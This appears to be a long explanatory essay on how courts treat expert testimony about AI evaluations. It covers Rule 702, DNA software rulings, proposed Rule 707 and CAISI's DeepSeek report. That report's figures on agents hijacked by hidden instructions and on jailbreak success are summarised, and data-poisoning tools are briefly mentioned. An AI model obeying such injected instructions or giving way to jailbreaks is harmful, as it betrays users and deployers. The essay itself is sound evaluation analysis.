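These requirements grew out of three Supreme Court cases. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), families blamed a morning sickness drug for birth defects. The Court told trial judges to check the reliability of scientific testimony themselves and suggested five factors: whether the technique can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it. Judges may consider other factors, and no single one is decisive.

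In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer on industrial chemicals. His experts relied partly on studies in which researchers injected baby mice with massive doses. The Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when the gap between it and the data is too great. Experts cannot bridge that gap with their own say-so, as the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Treat Your AI Like an Opposing Expert* (2026) summarises the rule.

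*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) held that the judge's duty to screen testimony for reliability covers engineers and every other kind of expert, not only scientists. A tyre analyst had examined a burst tyre, mostly by eye, and concluded that a defect caused the blowout. The trial judge did not doubt his qualifications, which included ten years at Michelin, but found his method unreliable and excluded his testimony. The Supreme Court upheld the decision.

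Qualification and reliability are therefore separate tests, and a witness must pass both. An AI evaluator's accreditation is evidence of qualification, but the judge must still examine the method behind the opinion. When the *Daubert* case returned to a lower court, the judges complained of receiving "only the experts' qualifications, their conclusions and their assurances of reliability". A witness can also qualify without a degree in the relevant field. In April 2025 a federal judge in New York admitted an expert in a product defect case who had no engineering degree and had used ChatGPT to confirm his opinions, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

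The drafters amended Rule 702 in 2023 because many judges were admitting weak testimony. These judges left doubts about an expert's data or methods to the jury as questions of weight, although the rule required judges to decide them as questions of admissibility. The amendment added the "more likely than not" standard to the text. It also tightened the last requirement, so that an expert's opinion may not go further than the data and method can support. The drafters were especially concerned about forensic experts who claim complete certainty, and they want judges to receive an estimate of a method's error rate where possible.

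Courts still disagree about how strict the 2023 amendments to Rule 702 require them to be. In 2026 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived testimony linking the painkiller acetaminophen to autism that a trial judge had excluded. The manufacturer and retailers objected that the ruling had "effectively nullified the 2023 amendments", but in October the court declined to reconsider (Mealey's, 2026).

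To have an expert admitted, a party also has to show only that the opinion is reliable, which is easier than showing that it is correct. A judge can admit two experts who contradict each other. In the notes printed with the rule, the committee even sees merit in never calling a witness an "expert" in front of the jury, so that the court does not seem to put its "stamp of authority" on the opinion. Critics have the same worry about official endorsement of AI evaluators.

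### Testimony that a chatbot is "safe for minors"

Suppose a 14-year-old boy harms himself after discussing it with a chatbot for several weeks in March, and his family sues. In September the company hires an evaluator with a doctorate in computer science and ten years' experience of testing software. She sends the chatbot 300 messages about self-harm, written to sound like a teenager's, and gets no dangerous replies. The company wants her to testify that the chatbot "is safe for minors". The family's lawyers could object under each part of the rule:

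| Requirement | Objection | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification | She knows how to test software but has no training in adolescent psychology | Have a psychologist decide which replies are dangerous |
| Help to the jury | The company has updated the chatbot since March | Test the version the boy used |
| Sufficient data | She sent single messages, but the boy had long conversations | Simulate conversations that last for weeks |
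| Reliable method | Nobody knows how many dangerous replies her scoring misses | Try the scoring on replies that psychologists have already labelled |
| Reliable application | "Safe" covers sexual content, eating disorders and other risks she did not test | Testify only about self-harm |

An expert's scoring method could be a serious weakness, because evaluators often use a second language model to grade thousands of replies. If the scoring is perfect, 300 tests with no recorded failures put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. If the grader misses half of all dangerous replies, the bound doubles to about 2%. If nobody has measured the grader's miss rate, there is no good way to calculate a bound.

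Even with perfect scoring, the opinion would have the same problem as the one in *Joiner*, which relied on mice that received doses unlike the electrician's. The evaluator tested the chatbot on 300 short messages, but the boy had long conversations with it. She may sincerely believe that a chatbot that handles short messages well will also handle long conversations well, but she has only her own say-so to support that.

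Suppose the company still has the March version and she repeats her tests on it, using scoring that she has checked against psychologists' labels. She could then probably say something like this:

> I sent 300 single messages, written to resemble teenagers' requests about self-harm, to the version the boy used. None of the replies met the written definition of a dangerous answer. If the messages were independent and typical of such requests, this result would be unlikely with a failure rate above 1%. I did not test long conversations or other risks to minors.

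Her data support this statement, and the family's lawyer can question her about each assumption. The statement might not help the company much, though. If the family claims only that the chatbot's safeguards weaken during long conversations, the judge might exclude even this statement because it does not address the dispute.

The family's own evaluator would have an easier task in one respect, because a single dangerous reply, properly recorded, proves that the chatbot *can* give one. But if he tried thousands of prompts to get it, he can't conclude from it that such replies are common or that the boy probably received one. Both evaluators should have to disclose every prompt they tried, including those that didn't help their side.

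### How judges have treated DNA software

Judges have more experience with complex software in criminal cases. A swab from a gun may contain DNA from several people, and programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele estimate a likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely that mixture would be if a suspect had contributed to it than if he had not. Morvillo Abramowitz's *AI Takes the Stand* treats the rulings on these programs as a preview of disputes over AI evidence.

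In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), police had found a pistol in a chest belonging to Daniel Gissantaner's roommate. The STRmix software linked Gissantaner to 7% of the DNA on it, from eight or nine cells, with a likelihood ratio of 49 million to 1. The trial judge excluded the result because she wanted testing by people independent of the developers and doubted that the state police laboratory had validated the software for such small amounts of DNA. Duke Law's *Amicus Brief in Gissander* (2020), from a group of legal scholars, supported her doubt about validation.

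The appeals court reversed her decision. It held that peer review does not require independent authors, because anonymous reviewers can find flaws in a developer's study. More than 50 peer-reviewed articles had examined STRmix, and people unconnected with its development had written at least two. One study compared DNA mixtures with the profiles of 300,000 people known not to have contributed. STRmix correctly excluded 99.1% of them, and most of the errors involved low likelihood ratios. The police laboratory had tested mixtures with even smaller contributions than Gissantaner's, although its summary did not mention them. The judges left the remaining gaps in the laboratory's data for cross-examination.

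An AI company could cite this ruling to defend its safety tests, but most such tests are less well validated than STRmix. Scientists had repeatedly tested the software on mixtures of DNA from known people to check whether it got the answer right. Few chatbot tests have a comparable record of finding deliberately planted flaws. The laboratory had also checked its own copy of STRmix under conditions like those in the case. For a chatbot evaluator, the equivalent would be validating the test on long conversations with teenagers, even if other researchers had already published good results for short questions.

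A month earlier, in *State v. Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division was less trusting of developers. New Jersey's criminal courts then used an older standard, under which a method had to be generally accepted in the relevant scientific field. At a hearing on general acceptance in the murder case, a co-founder of the company behind TrueAllele testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked to see the program's source code, the instructions its programmers had written. The company said the code was a trade secret.

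The court ordered access under a protective order for the company's secrets, but didn't decide whether the DNA evidence was admissible. It held that defendants facing evidence from novel DNA software can get the code and development records if they show a particular need for them. Judges must weigh the reasons for the request, how specific it is, how well they can protect the company's intellectual property, and any other relevant facts.

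The judges pointed to a DNA program that New York City had used in thousands of prosecutions. A 2017 review of its source code found that it did not work as intended. The judges also said analysts had found errors in STRmix after its developers had to reveal its code. STRmix (2021) responded that some of the briefs in the case had given incorrect information about its software. One of the briefs, by the technology and justice nonprofit Upturn (2020), makes a good general argument that a sound scientific method can still fail because programmers implemented it badly.

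In March 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result on TrueAllele's code. In *United States v. Anderson*, it upheld the admission of a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion although the defence had not received the source code. The defence already had the underlying algorithm, a log of changes to the code, and the chance to run the software on about 27,000 DNA profiles. The company had also compared TrueAllele's result with those of five other programs, which gave similar ratios. Of 42 validation studies, eight had passed peer review, and the government's expert had helped to write seven of those eight. The court left the expert's involvement in the studies for cross-examination.

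The expert put the chance of a false match this strong at about one in 146 trillion. Nobody could check that figure directly, because supporting it would take more than 400 trillion trials even if none produced such a match. The figure comes from a statistical model and is only as accurate as that model. A 2014 study had found a false positive rate of 0.005%, which is much less impressive but was easier to test.

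The two courts also disagreed about whose acceptance matters. The New Jersey judges counted computer science among the relevant fields, while the Third Circuit looked only to forensic DNA experts. If a court asks only other AI evaluators whether they accept a test of child safety, a small profession gets to approve its own methods, even though child psychologists might be much less convinced. The notes to Rule 702 offer some protection, because under them acceptance within a field proves little if the field itself is unreliable, as with astrology.

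For a chatbot, the equivalent of TrueAllele's source code is harder to identify. A language model's behaviour comes mostly from billions of numbers set during training, so reading its code would not reveal much. The opposing side would learn more from a working copy of the tested version, the evaluator's prompts, the model's complete replies and the scoring instructions. Courts could order the disclosure of these materials under the same kind of protection that New Jersey used.

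### Whether experience or accreditation can replace evidence

The *Pickett* judges relied on a 2016 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists who advise the White House. PCAST had reviewed the methods forensic experts use to compare DNA mixtures, fingerprints, bullets and other evidence. It concluded that neither experience nor good professional practice, including accreditation and certification, can substitute for evidence that a method works. For methods that depend on human judgement, it wanted experiments in which researchers test many examiners on samples with known answers and count their mistakes.

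The PCAST report helped bring about the 2023 amendment. In *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, Capra (2024), who worked with the committee that drafts the evidence rules, recalls that Eric Lander, a co-chair of the PCAST project, asked the committee to publish standards for forensic testimony. When Lander was told that the committee could publish notes only with a rule change, he asked whether it could "change a comma". It couldn't, but the report convinced Capra that a substantive amendment could limit overstated testimony.

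Prosecutors and forensic examiners objected strongly to the report. Attorney General Loretta Lynch said in 2016 that the Justice Department would not adopt its recommendations on admissibility. In 2021 the department published a longer reply, rejecting the idea that only one kind of experiment can validate a method or establish its error rate. The notes to Rule 702 give this position some support. Under them, experience alone can sometimes be a sufficient basis for expert testimony, but the witness must explain how the experience leads to the conclusion.

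PCAST had found enough published evidence for DNA software on mixtures of up to three people only where the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. Gissantaner's 7% was well below that. In 2018, STRmix's developers published results from 31 laboratories in direct response to PCAST, and the Sixth Circuit later cited a compilation from 31 laboratories to show that the software worked for smaller contributions. This is a good argument for stating limits precisely, because researchers then know what to test.

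PCAST's conclusion seems right for AI evaluators too. An accredited evaluator with long experience may be very good at noticing odd behaviour in a chatbot, and a jury could benefit from hearing what they noticed. But that experience does not show how often a particular test misses dangerous replies. Evaluators can measure that error rate more easily than most forensic scientists can measure theirs, by planting known flaws in copies of a chatbot and counting how many they find.

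Even very old methods may need this kind of evidence. *NJ Fingerprint Ruling Shows Forensic Reliability Isn't Static* (Pease, Strauss and Goff, 2026) reports that on June 29, 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously ordered a hearing on the reliability of fingerprint evidence. Prosecutors had cited four federal appeals rulings that accepted fingerprints, but the court pointed out that all four were older than the PCAST report, according to *New Jersey Supreme Court Orders Plenary Hearing Before Special Adjudicator* (Criminal Legal News). Closer scrutiny does not always lead to exclusion, however. In March 2025, a New Jersey trial judge held a hearing on STRmix and admitted its results in *State v. Caneiro* (Superior Court of New Jersey, 2025).

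### What courts have decided about AI evaluators

Courts have so far issued few rulings on the methods of people who test AI systems, mainly because the relevant lawsuits are new. In September 2026, OpenAI was asking a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged a mass shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Judges normally consider expert testimony only after a case survives a motion to dismiss. In a major suit over AI hiring tools, apparently *Mobley v. Workday*, the applicants were still collecting evidence for class certification in January 2026, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

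In the copyright case *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, authors accuse Databricks and its subsidiary Mosaic of using their books to build language models. Their expert tested whether a model had memorised the books, using another language model to help judge the results. The defendants argue that he merely prompted ChatGPT and repeated its answers, which does not make him an expert (Mealey's *Witness’s Reliance On AI Means He Can’t Be An Expert* (2026)). The plaintiffs reply that he should not be excluded for using a language model in testing (Mealey's *Authors* (2026)).

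The defendants have combined two objections that the judge should consider separately. An expert in language models doesn't lose his qualifications by using one. The stronger objection is that the model's judgements may be unreliable. The expert could show that they are reliable by comparing a sample of them with those of careful human readers. Judge Charles Breyer has scheduled a hearing for December 18, 2026, on the motions to exclude experts, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*. His ruling could be one of the first detailed decisions on an AI evaluation method under Rule 702.

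Some evaluators must first get access to the system. In July 2025 a court barred a University of Chicago professor, an expert for artists suing Stability AI, from seeing the company's confidential materials, the law blog Internet Cases (2025) reports. The professor had built tools that protect artwork from AI training or "poison" the models that use it. The court decided that the risk of competitive harm to the company outweighed the artists' need for his testimony (Internet Cases). It did not question his competence. But researchers who find ways to defeat AI systems are often best able to test them, so similar rulings could exclude some of the best-qualified critics.

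Companies also want access to their critics' tests. In December 2025 Anthropic asked a judge to make music publishers hand over the prompts and outputs from their investigators' tests of its chatbot Claude, according to Law360. The request is reasonable, because if the investigators got Claude to reproduce lyrics 50 times, a court needs to know whether they tried 60 prompts or 60,000. At a hearing on October 21, 2026, the judge did not rule on the central question of whether Anthropic's use of the lyrics was fair (The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on ‘fair use’ defence*).

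The clearest exclusions so far have come from careless use of AI in preparing testimony. Minnesota, defending a state law, hired Stanford professor Jeff Hancock to explain the dangers of deepfakes. He used a language model to help draft his declaration, which cited two articles that did not exist. The judge excluded the declaration despite Hancock's excellent qualifications because the errors had damaged his credibility, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025).

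In 2026 a federal court in Washington state excluded another expert's report for the same kind of mistake, holding that invented citations made the opinions inherently unreliable under Rule 702 (NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026)). The consequences were milder in the music publishers' case, where an Anthropic data scientist used Claude to format the citations in a declaration and one came out with the wrong title and authors. The judge struck only the affected passage, though Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025) notes that such an expert may still lose credibility.

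### England's declaration of compliance

In England and Wales, forensic experts who report on certain activities, such as DNA analysis, must tell the court whether they complied with a statutory code. The Forensic Science Regulator, a public official, sets the code, which took effect in October 2023 and requires accreditation for many of the activities it covers. Experts who did not comply must explain what they did to reduce the risk of error.

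Non-compliance does not automatically exclude the evidence. The court may consider the non-compliance, and the judge still decides whether the testimony is reliable enough to admit. A defence lawyer learns about a missing accreditation or an unvalidated method from the expert's own report, without having to uncover it.

The code does not list AI evaluation as an activity, and adding it would be hard while experts still disagree about basic methods. A simpler declaration could work sooner. An AI evaluator could state whether she holds an accreditation, whether its scope includes the tests in the case, and whether anyone has validated those tests for that use. Rule 702 doesn't require such a declaration, but a US judge could ask the same questions.

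Jurors may take "complies with the official code" to mean "is correct". A declaration about the evaluator's procedures has the same limits as any other credential, so PCAST's objection applies to it too. The declaration would be most useful if the expert also had to state the test's measured error rate, or admit that nobody has measured one.

### Whether jurors discount an expert who admits limits

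Courts rely heavily on cross-examination to expose weak evidence, on the assumption that jurors will give evidence less weight when they hear about its limits. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that they sometimes do, depending on what the expert tells them.

In *How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence* (2013), Brandon Garrett and Gregory Mitchell varied the testimony of a fingerprint examiner. Participants gave a match about the same weight whether the examiner described it in plain terms or claimed near certainty. They gave it less weight when the examiner admitted that an error was possible, regardless of which side's lawyer drew out the admission. But the admission had less effect if the examiner also explained the method. An AI evaluator's impressive account of her testing process might similarly distract jurors from its limits.

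In *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence* (2020), Garrett, William Crozier and Rebecca Grady tested how actual error rates affect verdicts. They gave 897 people written testimony about either fingerprints or a newer technique for comparing voices. Error rates reduced guilty votes among people who read about fingerprints, but not among those who read about voice comparison, which participants already trusted much less. Error rates may therefore matter most when jurors begin with too much confidence in a technique, but nobody knows whether jurors would treat a chatbot test more like a fingerprint or a voice comparison.

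Cautious wording alone seems to have little effect on verdicts. In *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony* (2020), Garrett, Nicholas Scurich and Crozier tested several softer phrases that judges and officials had recommended for linking a bullet to a gun. Most produced about as many guilty verdicts as the traditional claim of a match. Only the weakest phrase, that the examiner could not exclude the defendant's gun, significantly reduced guilty verdicts. Cross-examination did not change this pattern.

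These participants read about imaginary crimes and did not deliberate as a real jury would, so the results are only a rough guide to a trial about a chatbot. Still, they give judges a reason to be strict before the testimony begins. If a judge lets an evaluator call a chatbot "reasonably safe for minors" and expects jurors to take "reasonably" as a caution, many may hear only "safe". A statement that the evaluator sent 300 short messages and tested no long conversations is much harder to misunderstand.

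## AI output offered without an expert and proposed Rule 707

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 applies to expert witnesses, but a lawyer can sometimes put an AI system's conclusion before a jury without calling one. Proposed Rule 707 would hold that conclusion to the same standards as a human expert's opinion. A party would need evaluations of the AI system to prove that its output is reliable.

### How AI output can avoid Rule 702

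Suppose a police officer runs a picture from a shop's security camera through a face recognition program, which returns a suspect's name. If the prosecution calls a computer scientist to explain the match, the judge must examine the scientist's method under Rule 702. If it calls only the officer, the rule may not apply, because the officer is only reporting the program's output. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the advisory committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, describes such a witness in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) as someone who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works.

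The prosecution would still have to authenticate the printout by showing that it is what the prosecution claims it is. This is a low bar, since the judge needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the printout genuine. Under Rule 902(13), a written certificate can replace the witness. Authentication does not establish, however, that the printout names the right man.

The hearsay rule doesn't clearly help either. It generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them out of court, and software is not a person. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who points out that no evidence rule squarely prevents an officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to cover statements by AI, which would make them inadmissible unless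 one of the rule's exceptions applied.

Furman's committee considers hearsay a poor fit because the usual remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, which is impossible with a program. Hearsay law already has exceptions for speakers who can't come to court, including the dead, so this objection isn't decisive. But most of those exceptions rest on assumptions about human motives, such as that a dying person has little reason to lie. A judge deciding whether to trust a face match needs to know how often the program is wrong, and Rule 702's requirements for data and methods address that more directly than hearsay law does.

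### The August 2025 text and the May 2026 redraft

The committee began studying AI in 2023. In August 2025 it published a short new rule for public comment rather than amend Rule 702, which had just changed and applies to experts of every kind. It redrafted the new rule in May 2026 after reading the responses.

| | August 2025 text | May 2026 redraft |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "Machine-generated" evidence | Evidence that is a product of artificial intelligence |
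| What it exempts | "Simple scientific instruments" | Facts so well established that a judge can accept them without proof |
| Test for admission | Rule 702's four requirements, by cross-reference | The same four requirements, written out |
| Need for an expert | None stated | Ordinarily yes, but other proof may do in exceptional circumstances |
| Notice to the other side | Not in the rule's text | Reasonable notice, so that the other side has a fair chance to respond |

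Both versions apply only to output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a human. This condition excludes a lot of ordinary computer evidence. For example, police use Cellebrite software to copy the contents of phones, and Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, told the committee that a plain copy may need no expert. But if investigators feed the copied messages into an AI tool that infers who leads a drug ring, she wants the judge to examine that inference as an expert opinion.

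The redraft's definition of AI, taken from a 2020 statute, is still very broad. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set. This arguably includes a roadside breath tester, which predicts the alcohol in a driver's blood. The August text might have exempted the device as a simple instrument, but the redraft drops that exemption. The prosecution would have to persuade the judge that the device's reliability is beyond reasonable dispute, as courts already accept for distances on Google Maps.

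Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley who has advised the committee, suggested the term "computer-generated conclusions", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. That seems better than either draft's wording because the concern is computer inferences that the jury can't check for itself, and older statistical software can draw these too.

### What the commenters wanted

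The committee held two public hearings in January 2026 and received 59 written comments by the February deadline. Of these, three supported the August text without reservations, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The total number of comments later passed 70, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026).

The Department of Justice would prefer no rule. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the committee in May that the problem had not yet appeared in court. She added that judges can already demand an expert under Rule 611, which gives them general control over how the parties present evidence. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the existing rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). But those rules clearly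 apply only when an expert testifies. Rule 611 lets judges demand an expert but doesn't require them to, so different judges could treat two defendants facing the same software differently.

Others told the committee that unreliable AI evidence is already a problem. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association wrote that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Owens said federal defenders were seeing it too. Prosecutors and defenders both have an interest in whether this is seen as a current problem, and nobody seems to have counted the cases. Published rulings may miss many of them, since most federal defendants plead guilty and a judge rules on evidence only if someone objects.

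The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which promotes free enterprise, asked the committee to reject the rule for a different reason. It supported the goal but thought the text would encourage unreliable evidence. A lawyer who had always hired experts might read the August version as official permission to offer a printout instead. According to Law360, Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this". She is right about the law, but a rule that sets out this cheaper option may still lead more lawyers to take it. The redraft reduces this danger by ordinarily requiring an expert.

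Commenters also disagreed about whether an expert should be necessary every time. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, prepared three versions of the redraft to reflect the choice:

- The first would always require an expert to convince the judge that the output is reliable.
- The second would ordinarily require one but let the judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.
- The third would also require an expert at the trial itself, so that the other side had someone to cross-examine.

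Some commenters wanted to require an expert in every case. Others thought this too strict because unbiased validation tests, which measure how often a system gets known cases right, could show that the system works. Capra expected that as the technology improves, more kinds of output might not need an expert. The committee's members preferred the second version.

Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ) represents companies and defence lawyers. In its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the group urged the committee to consider whether the parties can properly test AI evidence at trial, after the judge has admitted it, when there is no expert to cross-examine.

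Written testimony for the January 15 hearing, published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, also objected to borrowing Rule 702's language. It argued that judges shouldn't have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" to fit algorithms, and that the committee should write standards for machines. Capra answered that many AI results reach court through an expert, so if machines had their own standards, a judge would have to apply two sets of rules to the same testimony.

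### Proving that a face recognition match is reliable

In the shop camera case, a human examiner who compared the camera picture with the suspect's photograph would testify as an expert, so the redrafted rule would apply to the program's match. The prosecution might offer no expert and instead ask the judge to accept a validation report on the program. A draft note accompanying the redraft lists what judges should consider.

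The first issue is whether anyone has validated the program in conditions similar enough to those in the case. A test on passport photographs reveals little about how accurately the program identifies a man in a cap from a dim picture taken from above. A better test would be to film volunteers with similar cameras and count how often the program named the wrong person.

The search must also be similar. Suppose a program wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. A false match is unlikely if the officer compares the picture with one suspect. But if the officer searches a database of a million photographs, the program will match about ten innocent people on average. If the culprit is in the database and the program finds him, only about one match in 11 is correct. If he isn't in the database, every match is wrong. A report that gives an error rate for single comparisons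 therefore can't support a match from a large search without this further calculation.

Under the note, the judge should also ask whether the program's training data represent the relevant population. Separate error rates for people of the suspect's age, sex and ethnicity would be the most useful evidence. An average error rate can hide a serious problem, as it could have in the gender-guessing software that Buolamwini and Gebru tested.

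Then the prosecution has to show that the report applies to what the officer did. The report should name the version of the program and its settings, especially how similar two faces must be before the program reports a match. The measured error rate may not apply if the police used an older version or a looser setting, or if the officer brightened or cropped the picture first.

The judge should look at what records the system keeps and whether someone else can reproduce the result. For a face match, this would mean keeping the original picture, any edited copies and the full list of candidates with their scores. The defence needs to know, for example, if the suspect was only the fourth name on the list.

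Finally, the draft note says the judge should consider whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the defence and outside researchers can access it, for example through research licences. In *Gissantaner*, the Sixth Circuit held that peer review of DNA software doesn't require independent authors. The note would not forbid studies by developers, but it would give judges an explicit reason to ask for independent ones. It doesn't mention accreditation.

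### When a validation report replaces the expert

Nobody can fully explain how a modern face recognition program reaches a particular match. Under the draft note, a judge should usually find a process unreliable if nobody can explain it. But the party offering the output can overcome this by having an expert show how the system was trained and by proving that it rarely makes mistakes, for example with validation studies. Since most powerful AI systems are hard to explain, this exception could easily become the normal route, and admitting AI evidence would then depend mostly on evaluations.

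The evaluators might never have to appear in court. Rule 104(a) frees judges from most evidence rules when they decide what to admit, so a judge could rely on a written report whose author never testifies. Even when the redraft requires an expert, Roth reads the word "provide" as letting the expert testify by affidavit, a sworn written statement, in which case the jury might see only the match and the officer.

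A single report could also be used in hundreds of trials. This would help because few defendants could afford to commission a careful independent study. But an error in the study would affect every case that relied on it, and judges might keep citing the first ruling that accepted the program long after the developer had changed it. A judge who accepts a report in place of an expert should therefore at least state which version and use of the program the report supports.

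The draft note acknowledges that the lack of cross-examination is a concern. The defence could respond with its own expert, with contrary studies, or by showing that the program gives a different answer when run on the same picture again. All of these require money or access to the program. The note also suggests that the judge warn jurors that machines make mistakes and tell them not to assume a result is reliable because a machine produced it. Such a general warning may have little effect, since softer wording from firearm examiners mostly failed to change mock jurors' verdicts. The judge could instead give the jury the measured error rate and explain how the test differed from the case.

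For these reasons, the third version of the redraft, with an expert at trial, seems better when prosecutors offer contested AI evidence in a criminal case. It would cost more and be excessive for an undisputed map distance, but a person facing prison has a strong claim to question someone who understands the evidence.

### The rule's status after the October 2026 meeting

In May 2026 the advisory committee agreed that the redraft had changed so much that it would need a new round of public comment, but decided not to seek one yet. Furman's report for the June meeting of the committee that oversees the federal court rules recommended no action on Rule 707 for now. The advisory committee first wanted to hear from technical experts and practising lawyers about how to define AI, how to prove reliability and whether courts need the rule at all.

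The committee heard from speakers in Boston on October 15. They struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from "ordinary uses of software", according to *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) by the law firm Baker Botts. The committee also discussed a separate proposal on deepfakes, which are realistic fakes made with AI. N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA* reports that only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had dealt with a claim that evidence was a deepfake. That figure is a reason for caution about the deepfake rule, but it doesn't measure how often parties offer AI conclusions without an expert, which is the problem Rule 707 addresses.

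The prospects for either rule now look poor. Overley (2026) reported on November 3, in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. The obstacles included the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. Bellin's abstract describes the federal proposal as already dead, which is true of the August 2025 text but premature for the redraft.

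Even if revived, Rule 707 would take years to come into force. Furman told the committee in May that a deepfake rule published in the summer of 2026 could not take effect before December 2028. On the same timetable, a version of Rule 707 published in the summer of 2027 could not take effect before December 2029. The rule would bind only federal courts, although many states model their evidence rules on the federal ones.

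In the meantime, when an officer presents a printout, a defence lawyer can ask the judge to require an expert under Rule 611. The draft note has no legal force, but the lawyer can use its questions to show the judge what the officer cannot answer.

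## Test reports by government institutes

AI evaluators who work for governments don't depend on developers for income, and they sometimes get access to models that nobody else outside the developer has seen. Judges, buyers and journalists therefore have good reasons to take their reports seriously. But government tests support only the same narrow conclusions as private ones.

### What the American and British institutes publish

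The American institute, CAISI, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Congress has considered making CAISI a licensing office for private verifiers. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, who often supply versions with weaker safeguards so that testers can see what the models can do. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

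Only a few of the results are public. CAISI's published reports include evaluations of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. This selection follows from the AI Action Plan, in which the White House told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. The reports include American models mainly for comparison, and readers learn much less about those models' weaknesses.

Britain's AISI publishes research on test methods, such as its work on computing budgets, and findings about some named models.

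Neither institute certifies or approves models. CAISI wrote in its 2025 report on DeepSeek that including a model in the report "does not imply recommendation or endorsement", as MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported. When the British government introduced its institute in 2023, it said that the institute was not a regulator and would not designate any system as "safe" in its evaluations. The government doubted that the available techniques could justify that label.

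### The September 2025 report on DeepSeek

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some of them public and some that it had built privately with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the press release, gives these main results:

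| What CAISI tested | Result | A limit on what it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Software and hacking tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1 | The gap was smaller in other fields |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less than V3.1 for similar performance | Prices and models change |
| Hijacking of agents by hidden instructions | Agents using R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to obey than agents using leading American models | The attacks took place in a simulation |
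| Jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) | R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models | CAISI used one common technique |
| Political bias | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | CAISI did not look for American bias in the same way |

The performance figures describe V3.1, DeepSeek's most capable model, while the security figures describe R1-0528, its most secure. The hijacking result is a ratio that could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, and a company deciding whether to let an agent read its email needs the actual rates.

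CAISI called its results preliminary and said its measurements were "known to have methodological limitations". It also said it was not asserting any model's "superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general".

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the same report very differently. He said the report was "clear that American AI dominates" and that it showed relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The first claim has some support, since the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The second goes well beyond the data, because CAISI tested only one foreign company's models, and those results cannot show whether a French model is dangerous to rely on. The security results are a good reason to be careful with agents built on these DeepSeek models, but they provide little evidence about the risk of using one to summarise a document that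 contains no hidden instructions.

Eric Hartford, who makes AI models with their safeguards removed, called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he objects that outsiders cannot reproduce tests on private benchmarks. He also argues that talk of national security blurs the difference between using DeepSeek's own app, which sends data to China, and running a downloaded model locally, which does not. Some people had apparently concluded from the report that the models contained spyware, but the report gave no evidence of this.

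Hartford is right about the gap between the data and the message, but some of his criticisms are weaker. He complains that CAISI did not compare DeepSeek with other open models, but the comparison included gpt-oss, which is open. He also does not mention that developers can't train on the questions in private benchmarks, so a high score is more likely to reflect real ability. CAISI could meet most of his objection to private benchmarks by letting a few independent researchers inspect them under a confidentiality agreement.

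People distorted even accurate numbers when they repeated them. MeriTalk reversed the cost comparison and reported that DeepSeek's models cost 35% more. If one model costs 35% less than another, the other costs about 54% more. Hartford described the same result as a price per token, but CAISI had compared the cost of reaching similar performance.

### How the 2026 reports improved

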